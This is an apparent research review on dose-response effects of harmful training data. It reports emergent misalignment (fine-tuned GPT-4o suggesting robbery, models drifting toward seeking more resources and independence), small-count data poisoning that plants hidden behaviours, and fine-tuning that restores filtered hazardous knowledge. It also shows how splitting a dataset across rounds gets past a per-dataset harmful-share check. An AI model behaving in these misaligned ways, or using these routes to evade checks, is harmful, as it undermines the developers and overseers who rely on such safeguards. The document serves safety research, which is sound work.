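| Straight line from 0 to 1.2 percent, LlavaGuard | 0.6 percent |
| The same, ShieldGemma | 0.7 percent |
| The same, Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 0.9 percent |
| The same, LlamaGuard | just over 1.2 percent |
| Straight line from 0 to 0.6 percent, LlavaGuard | 0.4 percent |
| Fitted curve | 0.3 percent |

The limit varies about fourfold with the choice of classifier and calculation. The line from 0 to 0.6 percent uses the sample of 4,000 prompts, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others. The fitted curve also relies on the datasets with shares of 5 and 9.6 percent. To reach those shares in the full-size datasets, the researchers duplicated equal numbers of unsafe images from each category, which changed the mix of categories as well as the number of unsafe images.

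Randomness in training adds more uncertainty. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models at a share of zero and five at 1.2 percent, changing only the random seed, and generated several sets of images from each. Rates for the models at zero ranged from 11.4 to 20.1 percent, a much wider spread than the two-point rise. The averages at the two shares, 17.7 and 21.8 percent, still differ by about 4 points, so the straight-line estimate remains 0.6 percent. The BMDL, the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval, is about 0.4 percent if the ten models' averages are taken at face value.

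In the published grid of results, the first row and the first column contain the same five figures at both shares of harmful data, so some entries are probably copying errors. Two seeds in a separate retraining gave rates within 0.4 points of each other, which suggests that the true spread may be smaller than the grid shows.

The two-point rise is a choice. Toxicologists usually use 10 percent extra risk, which here would mean unsafe output of 24.9 percent. On a straight line between the results at 1.2 and 5 percent harmful data, that corresponds to a share of about 4.6 percent. A developer who adopted this standard wouldn't have to remove any images from the original dataset.

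A single limit on the share of unsafe images also treats them all as equally harmful. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe training images, but unsafe output in that category rose by only 0.8 points as the unsafe share of the dataset rose from 0 to 9.6 percent. Nudity made up 28 percent of the unsafe images, and output in that category rose by 2.4 points. Separate limits for each category would be harder to set but would probably prevent more unsafe output for each image removed.

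### Whether any share is safe

The experiment does not establish that unsafe images follow the one-hit model, which is what "no safe dose" would mean if taken literally. The smallest nonzero share tested was 0.6 percent, so any claim about smaller shares is extrapolation. A curve that stayed flat up to 0.2 percent and then rose could fit the results just as well.

The effect of smaller shares would be very difficult to measure. The fitted curve predicts a rise of about 0.6 points at a share of 0.1 percent. If models varied as much as the five trained on no unsafe images, researchers would need roughly 200 models at each share to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise.

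The title is easier to defend if it means that even a share of zero is unsafe. The model trained on no images that LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe output for 16.6 percent of prompts. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0 percent of the remaining images, almost as large a share as LlavaGuard had removed, so the actual share of unsafe images was not quite zero.

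To test this explanation, Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of the four classifiers flagged and retrained the model. The rate fell to 13.6 percent, a drop small enough that chance could account for part of it. When they trained on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard classified as safe, the rate was 23.1 percent, higher than with the original, unfiltered synthetic dataset.

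The most likely explanation is that the model combines harmless elements into harmful pictures. A model that has learned to draw people, knives and red paint may need no violent examples to draw a stabbing, so removing unsafe images from the training data can't prevent this. Replacing the text encoder was more effective. This component converts a prompt into a form the image generator can use, and the developers of the replacement had trained it to suppress unsafe content. With no unsafe images in the training data, the replacement lowered the rate of unsafe output from 16.6 to 9.6 percent.

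Later training can also undo much of the benefit of removing unsafe images from the pretraining data. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 3,350 attractive images that all four classifiers rated safe. This raised unsafe output by 8.7 points, to 25.3 percent, in the model pretrained on no unsafe images. The increase is about twice the effect of leaving the original 1.2 percent of unsafe images in the pretraining data. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic images of every kind, including unsafe ones. The pretraining data still mattered, since the model with a 9.6 percent share of unsafe images produced more unsafe output after fine-tuning, at 32.2 percent.

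The measured effect came entirely from the adversarial prompts. With harmless prompts, every model produced between 0.5 and 1.5 percent unsafe images, with no trend as the share of harmful data rose. With adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3 percent when none of the pretraining data was harmful to 29.2 percent when 9.6 percent of it was. The benchmark dose therefore depends on who uses the model. If only one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, the 9.6 percent share would add just 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, and none of the datasets would reach the two-point limit. A developer that expected determined misuse, for instance because it planned to publish the weights, would get a much stricter limit on the share of harmful data from the same results.

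### Filtering biology text from a language model

Filtering training data may work better for technical knowledge than for violent images. An image model can combine harmless elements into a violent scene, but a language model that has never read about a particular laboratory technique will have trouble working it out.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed terms common in papers on subjects such as dangerous viruses, and looked for documents containing at least two of them. A strict filter removed all of these documents, which made up 8.4 percent of the text in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used a classifier to choose which of these documents to keep, and removed about 5 percent of the text in the final stage.

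The researchers used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models had learned. Its questions are fairly harmless but serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. One version of the test was ordinary multiple choice, excluding questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either version.

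| Filter in the main and final stages | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict, then strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strict, then milder | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Milder, then milder | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Milder, then strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to roughly chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept at least half of their advantage over chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing between options, but some real knowledge may have survived. The filters had little effect on general ability and added less than 1 percent to training compute.

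These results don't give a dose-response curve. The 8.4 percent is the share of documents removed, and many of those were probably harmless because the researchers preferred to remove too much. Nobody knows how much hazardous text the original data contained. The researchers also released a model trained with a filter that removed only 0.94 percent of the documents in the main stage, but they left it out of their main experiments. Testing that model would help show how much filtering is necessary. To get a full curve, researchers would have to add known amounts of hazardous text back in steps, as Friedrich and colleagues did with images.

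Filtering is most attractive for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them to remove safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge to filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. An attacker could train for longer at little extra cost, but would first need the documents. Assembling the original collection of questions and papers cost its creators more than $200,000.

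Filtered models can still use information they are given, and they did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A second method, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A limit on training data is therefore a poor guide to what an AI agent can do if it can search the web, although its user could presumably run the same search without it.

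### Harmful data that makes correction easier

Removing all offensive language from the training data may be a mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained language models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They trained two models at each share of 4chan posts, from 0 to 25 percent of the data.

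They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Correction | No 4chan data | 10 percent 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

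Steering adjusts a model's internal signals as it writes, to push it away from toxic language. Training on toxic data made the model's output more harmful before any correction, much as unsafe images did in the image experiment, but less harmful after each correction.

Li and colleagues think that when a model is trained on few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity damages other abilities. They think that more examples give the model a more distinct representation, which is easier to suppress. In support of this, they found that a simple classifier using the model's internal signals recognised toxic text more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

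With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 percent of the pretraining data was harmful, and it rose again at higher shares. With preference training, it was lowest at 15 percent. Models corrected by these methods thus have a U-shaped dose-response curve, and a rule that allowed no harmful data would exclude the shares that produced the least toxicity.

Strong steering made the model trained with toxic data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But with weak steering, that model was both less toxic and better at prediction than the clean model with strong steering, so its advantage doesn't come only from stronger steering.

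It is unclear whether the same share would suit a large commercial model, because these models were small and adding 4chan posts also increased the total amount of training text. In a test on 200 prompts, attacks succeeded against the strongly steered models 38.5 percent of the time when they were trained with toxic data and 46 percent when they were trained without it, a difference that could be chance. The approach is also less suited to models whose weights are published, because users can leave out the steering and then have a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean data.

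O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. A model may need to recognise a general tendency, such as being abusive, to avoid it, and it can pick up the tendency from many kinds of text. Precise facts about a virus appear in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents doesn't learn them. The image results partly fit this hypothesis. Nudity and sexual content increased strongly with the share of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with it. If the hypothesis is right, a limit close to zero makes more sense for technical instructions than for insults.

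### When in pretraining to intervene

A limit on the share of harmful data does not specify when in training the model sees it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of safety interventions for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The interventions kept some information from harmful text but changed how it was presented. The researchers rewrote passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into examples of refusals, and in some versions marked harmful text with a special tag.

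One model was trained on this material from the start. Two others were trained on safe text alone until the material was added after 20 or 60 percent of training, and a fourth was trained only on safe text. With the usual method of generating text, the models that started on the material at 20 or 60 percent were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 20 percent gave the best results.

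The results from the model trained only on safe text do not contradict the case for filtering biology text, because Sam and colleagues tested whether models complied with harmful requests, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested models' knowledge. A model can comply with a request for weapon-making instructions but lack the knowledge to give correct ones.

The best timing also depended on how the model generated text. Sam and colleagues tried a method called SafeBeam, in which the model generates several continuations and drops those it predicts are most likely to lead to the harmful tag. With SafeBeam, introducing the tagged text from the start of training generally worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. But against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to defeat the safeguards, starting 20 or 60 percent of the way through training worked better,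 even with SafeBeam.

Models that started on the altered text earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The first model trained on the mixture containing this text for all 600 billion tokens, the second for 480 billion and the third for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not increase steadily with the amount. That means more altered text isn't always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, as Li and colleagues found for toxic posts. Researchers could settle the question by giving every model the same amount of altered text and changing only when it appears.

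## Small doses of harmful data in fine-tuning

In the pretraining experiments, the harmful outputs mostly resembled the harmful data. Training on unsafe images led to unsafe images, and training on toxic posts led to toxic text. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can also change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect. Jan Betley and colleagues had already discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Wang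 and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects also causes it.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. A malicious character might well give bad advice about cars, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the character along with its other habits. As evidence, the researchers found an internal feature, which they call the toxic persona, that was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they artificially increased its activation in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers.

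### OpenAI's mixtures

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much of a fine-tuning dataset a developer would have to check to avoid misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers, then asked each model 44 questions that might bring out malicious or unethical replies. With health advice, 25 percent incorrect answers (1,500 examples) were enough to cause misalignment. With code it took 75 percent, and the effect was mild.

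Activity in the toxic persona feature was an earlier warning sign. It rose substantially when only 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, while the models still scored zero for misalignment.

Wang and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a lower bound. Other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of deliberately planted data.

### Doses from 1 to 99 percent

Kaplan (2026) tested more doses in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October. He took 6,000 medical questions with correct answers and replaced between 1 and 99 percent of the answers with subtly harmful ones, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. He fine-tuned two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

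Kaplan's main test had 30 basic questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources, access or independence than its task needed. He calls the change in the share of acceptable answers "drift", and measures it against the same model fine-tuned only on correct medical advice. The table gives the drift in percentage points, with a dash where he did not report a result.

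| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −1.5 | – | – |
| 5 percent | −0.6 | – | – |
| 7.5 percent | 0.0 | – | – |
| 25 percent | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50 percent | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75 percent | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90 percent | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 95 percent | −9.6 | – | – |
| 99 percent | −13.6 | – | – |
| 100 percent | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

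The smallest dose at which Kaplan detected drift was 90 percent with reasoning on, but the same model had clearly drifted at 50 percent with reasoning off. The drop at 25 percent with reasoning off could be chance, because his test could reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more at that dose. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is therefore 75 percent with reasoning on and 25 percent with it off, although the weights are identical.

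A benchmark dose shows the same gap. Suppose a developer will accept a drop of 5 points. On straight lines between the nearest results, the corresponding shares are:

reasoning off: 25 + 25 × (5 − 4.7) / (15.0 − 4.7) ≈ 26 percent

reasoning on: 75 + 15 × (5 − 1.2) / (8.7 − 1.2) ≈ 83 percent

A developer that tested only with reasoning on could therefore choose a limit about three times too high for customers who turn reasoning off to save money. In a separate run, even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing the drop at the 75 percent dose from 21 points to 5.

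The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so the fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning harm and then concealing it, since misaligned reasoning led to an acceptable answer in under 2 percent of replies.

The limit also depends on which effect the developer wants to prevent. With reasoning off, the model trained on 25 percent harmful answers gave harmful advice on 8 percent of new medical questions, while the model trained on correct answers gave none. Harmful medical advice appeared at a lower dose than clear drift on the broader questions.

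Kaplan asked every question twice, but for most doses he trained only one model. He repeated the training at 75 percent for Qwen and at 100 percent for both models, and the results agreed with the first runs. The figures are still rough, since three measurements of the 75 percent Qwen model without reasoning gave drops of 30, 21 and 23 points.

### Whether a small share is safe

GPT-4o doesn't reason before answering, so Kaplan's results with reasoning off are the closest comparison with OpenAI's. In both experiments, medical data had broad effects at somewhere between a quarter and a half of the dataset, but neither experiment establishes a share below which emergent misalignment does not occur. With reasoning on, which hides most of the effect, Kaplan's confidence interval at 1 percent runs from a drop of 4.2 points to a rise of 1.5.

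Detecting smaller effects would take much larger tests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Asking the same few questions thousands of times would not be enough, because a model's replies to one question tend to resemble each other.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the dataset contains no harmful answers, and a limit on harmful data can't prevent this. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone, the share of harmful requests that Llama refused fell by 19 percentage points, and the share that Qwen without reasoning refused fell by 31. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they fit earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals.

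### Which examples matter, and how many

A limit on the share or number of harmful examples counts them all equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether such examples have equal effects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice from Wang and colleagues' collection. Afterward, about 45 percent of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. They estimated how strongly each example pushed the model's weights in the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely.

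Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate by about 5 points, to 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it by almost 10 points. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models on each version of the data, so an unusual training run is unlikely to explain the gap. Each reduced dataset had 4,720 examples, all harmful, so neither the share nor the number of harmful examples can account for the difference.

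Ratings of how harmful examples look are only a partial substitute for measuring their influence. When Paulo and colleagues removed the examples that an automatic classifier rated most harmful, the misalignment rate hardly changed. The classifier could tell bad advice from good almost perfectly, so it would still help a developer clean a mixed dataset. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these traits explained only part of their effect. Influence scores from one model worked less well on another, so a developer weighting examples by influence would probably have to recalculate the weights for each model.

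Paulo and colleagues also found that about 5 percent of the bad advice, or 295 examples, caused roughly as much misalignment as all of it. One percent was too little in a single pass. But when they repeated the most influential 1 percent to keep the total amount of training constant, those 59 examples produced most of the full effect.

By contrast, GPT-4o scored zero for misalignment when OpenAI fine-tuned it on mixtures with 5 percent incorrect data (300 incorrect examples and 5,700 correct ones). The models and subjects differ, but the most likely explanation is that the correct examples held the effect back. For emergent misalignment, as for unsafe images, the share of harmful data seems to matter more than the number of harmful examples.

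### More explicit harm, less misalignment

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) examined whether blatantly harmful examples have a stronger effect than mild ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on four harmful datasets and compared the results with separate ratings of how explicit the harm in each dataset was.

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
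|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1 percent |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7 percent |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9 percent |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4 percent |

The sports advice was the most explicitly harmful of the four datasets, but it produced less than a third as much misalignment as the milder medical advice, which produced the most. Misalignment rose and then fell as the data became more explicitly harmful, so a rule that allowed more of the milder-looking data would have allowed more of the medical advice. The results come from a single random seed, and the datasets differ in subject as well as explicitness, so the exact order could change.

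In a more controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers within each subject, and the subtle ones also caused slightly more misalignment on average. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because obviously wrong data led to more absurd answers, which the graders classed as incoherent.

The form of the data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the same content written as advice and as code, for example by turning an answer about blood donation into a computer function that returned the same bad advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code versions caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. They also found that models misbehaved most on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Many of the usual test questions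 ask for advice or opinions, which may be why bad advice seems to cause more misalignment than bad code. A test of programming tasks might rank them differently.

The same data can also have different effects under different training methods. Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. When the training data was insecure code, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. The difference held across four training runs of each kind. But full fine-tuning produced the 21.7 percent rate with medical advice, so it isn't generally safer.

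### A constant number of poisoned documents

Percentages are particularly misleading when an attacker plants the data. Researchers reported in October 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed to give a language model a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant as models grew.

Larger models usually train on more data, so a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of it. If 500 poisoned documents are enough for an attack, they make up 0.05 percent of a dataset of one million documents but only 0.00005 percent of a dataset of one billion. A limit of 0.01 percent would allow 100 poisoned documents in the smaller dataset, which is too few for the attack, but 100,000 in the larger one, which is 200 times as many as the attacker needs.

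Clean data may offer less protection against hidden behaviours triggered by a rare phrase than against emergent misalignment. A correct medical answer contradicts a harmful answer to a similar question, but training on ordinary documents that never contain the trigger phrase may do little to remove the hidden behaviour.

### Exposure that later training hides

A developer can reverse emergent misalignment with a small amount of correct data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned, using about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers, though the harmful training may still have affected it in other ways.

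In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared copies of the same model. They gave one copy safety training with 1,000 examples. They trained another on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. Both copies complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. But when the researchers trained both on the same new harmful examples, the copy that had already been trained on harmful data began to comply sooner. The pattern held for models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, with three training runs at each size.

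Yang and colleagues also looked for harmful ideas in the models' internal signals while the models were still refusing. On average, they found slightly more in the copies with earlier exposure. An auditor with access to the weights might therefore find traces of a model's history before any further training.

The exposed copy also had an extra round of training, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the harmful content. This matters because fine-tuning on correct advice also changed refusals in Kaplan's results. A third copy, given 1,000 harmless examples before its safety training, would help separate the two causes. Still, two models with equal refusal rates may respond differently to the next dose.

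### Choosing a measure of dose

No single measure fits all these effects.

| Effect | Best measure of dose | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Share of harmful examples in each round of fine-tuning | Which examples, their format, the training method and whether the model reasons |
| Hidden behaviour planted by an attacker | Number of poisoned documents | How well the documents are designed for the attack |
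| Susceptibility to later harmful training | Total harmful exposure over the model's history | The order of training and the effect of harmless fine-tuning |

The words "in each round" matter because a customer can split a dataset across rounds. Suppose a developer lets customers fine-tune its model and rejects any dataset in which more than 10 percent of the examples are harmful. A customer has 5,700 correct examples and 300 harmful ones. If the developer checks only the total, the data passes at 5 percent, regardless of the order in which the customer uses the examples.

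If the customer mixes the harmful and correct examples together, the model might show no visible misalignment, as in OpenAI's experiment. If the customer trains on the harmful examples last, that round contains only harmful data, and Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that 300 examples could be enough for a large effect. If the harmful examples come first, the correct ones may remove the visible misalignment but leave the model more susceptible to the next customer's data. These predictions combine results from different models, so the developer would have to test them on its own model. It should test with reasoning both on and off, and compare the results with those from a model fine-tuned only on the correct examples.

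## Sorting biological training data into access tiers

Limits on harmful examples apply when a developer already has the data and is deciding how much of it to use. Governments could also control who gets the most dangerous data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose this for biology in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorting data about viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). An overlapping group, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), make the policy case in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*.

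Jassi Pannu, an author of both papers, explains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that the concern is with models that learn from biological data, not off-the-shelf chatbots. A genomic language model, for example, learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. Scientists use such models to predict what a mutation does or design new sequences. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep depending on large datasets, so controlling the data would give governments some control over what the tools can do.

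More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data around the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, not these five tiers.

### The five tiers

The tiers depend on what a model could learn from the data, and the controls accumulate from one tier to the next.

| Tier | What the data could teach a model | Access and main added controls |
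|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; most biological data | Open; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access; logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between hosts, persist in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users; hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
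| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, and evade immunity or medicines | Approved uses; work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural strains | Pre-screening; the closest identity checks and record-keeping |

The names resemble the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the numbers don't correspond. A virus's genome on its own is BDL-1, whether the virus infects people or tomato plants. If researchers add measurements of how well versions of a human virus spread, the data moves to BDL-3. Data on a variant that spreads better than any known natural strain may be BDL-4. In this first version, all the restricted tiers concern viruses, so data about bacteria falls into BDL-0.

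In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY does this for health records in England. If scientists trained a model on the most hazardous data, they could not take its weights out of the environment either.

### Why the tiers have no numbers

Cells and organisms are so complicated that a virus's genome reveals little about how easily it spreads. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore expect functional data, which links a virus's genes to its behaviour, to be especially important for dangerous capabilities. A model might learn more about transmission from a small table of laboratory measurements than from millions of genomes, but a limit on data volume would restrict only the genomes.

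Evo 2, a genomic language model from the Arc Institute and its partners, illustrates the difference. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, it was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, so if their filter worked, the whole dataset was BDL-0.

The amount of data still matters, because a model may not learn anything general from a handful of measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could specify how much data of each kind belongs in a tier. Whoever wrote those rules would need dose-response experiments like the one on unsafe images, but with biological data. They would also have to decide whether to count related datasets together, since several laboratories could each publish an amount just below the limit.

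The tiers are based on the assumption that models can't learn the abilities BDL-3 is meant to control from BDL-1 data, which Bloomfield and colleagues admit may be wrong. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce. If future models can also infer transmissibility from this BDL-1 data, the tiers would need revision.

### Why only new data

The rules would not cover existing datasets, because nobody can recall data that is already on the web. In a passage quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), the *Science* paper calls for limits on "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data". It compares these limits to the rules for research with private health records.

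The objection that anyone who wants to train a dangerous model can use data that is already public is persuasive for BDL-1, since many viral genomes are freely available, but less so for functional data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a chapter of the National Academies' report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If the most informative measurements have yet to be made, a rule that starts now could still protect most of them.

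### What ESM3 and Evo 2 could not do

Some developers already voluntarily withhold viral data from training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases, one of which is ESM3-open, an open version of the protein model ESM3. Its developers removed sequences unique to viruses from the training data, along with sequences on an American government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. ESM3-open did noticeably worse on tests about viruses.

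Evo 2 was worse at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses than that of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which were in its training data. It also predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses poorly. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that when its developers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

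Evo 2 remained useful for other work despite the exclusion. It predicted the effects of mutations in human and bacterial proteins about as well as similar protein models. After further training on bacteriophage genomes, it also designed new bacteriophages. Scientists tested 285 of these designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses might eventually treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

These results come from the developers. For Evo 2, part of the evidence compares one model's performance on different kinds of virus, and some viruses may be harder to predict whatever the training data. Training the same model twice, with and without the excluded viruses, would be a cleaner test.

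Not all developers exclude this data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data includes human pathogens. It argues that these models pose much less risk than Evo because they produce numerical summaries of sequences for analysis and do not generate new sequences.

### What later training restored

Evo 2's weights are public, so others can train it further. Black and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on viruses that infect humans and another, as a control, on bacteriophages. They then measured perplexity on 12 human-infecting viruses that neither copy had seen. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed at random would have a perplexity of 4.

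| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on unseen viruses | Typical probability of the correct letter |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, for comparison | 4.00 | 25 percent |
| Before fine-tuning | 3.83 | 26 percent |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 27 percent |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 3.55 | 28 percent |

Even the last version was not much better than guessing on unseen viruses. Its perplexity fell to 2.16 on the viruses in its fine-tuning data, so it had mostly learned those particular genomes. The control copy, trained without any human viruses, achieved about a third of the improvement on unseen viruses, and the remaining difference between the two copies was not statistically significant.

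A second test measured whether the models could recognise mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, evade immunity. Given one mutation that does and one that does not, the copy fine-tuned on human viruses would rank them correctly about 59 percent of the time, while the other two versions did no better than chance. Fine-tuning restored some ability, but less than people could already get from a specialised tool, which scored about 80 percent.

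The experiment may understate what fine-tuning can do. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have damaged the model, and they did not test whether it could design viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of Evo 2, reports quick recovery in some cases and limited recovery in others, and the researchers doubted that filtering is enough on its own. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models seem to have held up better.

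There is fairly good evidence that withholding viral data weakens a model's knowledge of viruses, and weaker evidence about how much fine-tuning restores. There is very little evidence for the distinctions between the upper tiers. The developers withheld mainly sequences, and Black and colleagues added back only sequences, all of which would be BDL-1 data. None of these experiments tested whether functional data gives a model more dangerous abilities. The modest gain in recognising immune evasion is a small sign against the tiers, because the model learned something about a BDL-3 property from BDL-1 data. Bloomfield and colleagues present the tiers as hypotheses to test.

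Supporters can still use the fine-tuning results to argue for controlling data at its source. A developer achieves little by leaving data out of an open model if anyone can download the data and fine-tune the model on it. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data "where no one can track who downloads it". Developers could also publish model weights with less worry if the sensitive data were hard to get.

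### An outbreak under the rules

The most serious practical objection is that access controls could slow data sharing during outbreaks, when scientists need to share data quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of SARS-CoV-2 openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used this work to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

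The blogger thinks much of this early research might have been BDL-3 or even BDL-4. The genome itself would have been BDL-1 under the published definitions. Managed access to a genome need not cause much delay. For example, GISAID, a database of influenza and other viral genomes, already asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Approval to use BDL-3 data could take far longer. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sometimes take months to decide who may see human genetic data.

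Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. The *Science* paper suggests that expert panels could grant such exceptions. The blogger, who otherwise admires the proposal, replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would become. A panel would have had to decide while the evidence was still unclear, and the decision might have been needed before the panel could meet.

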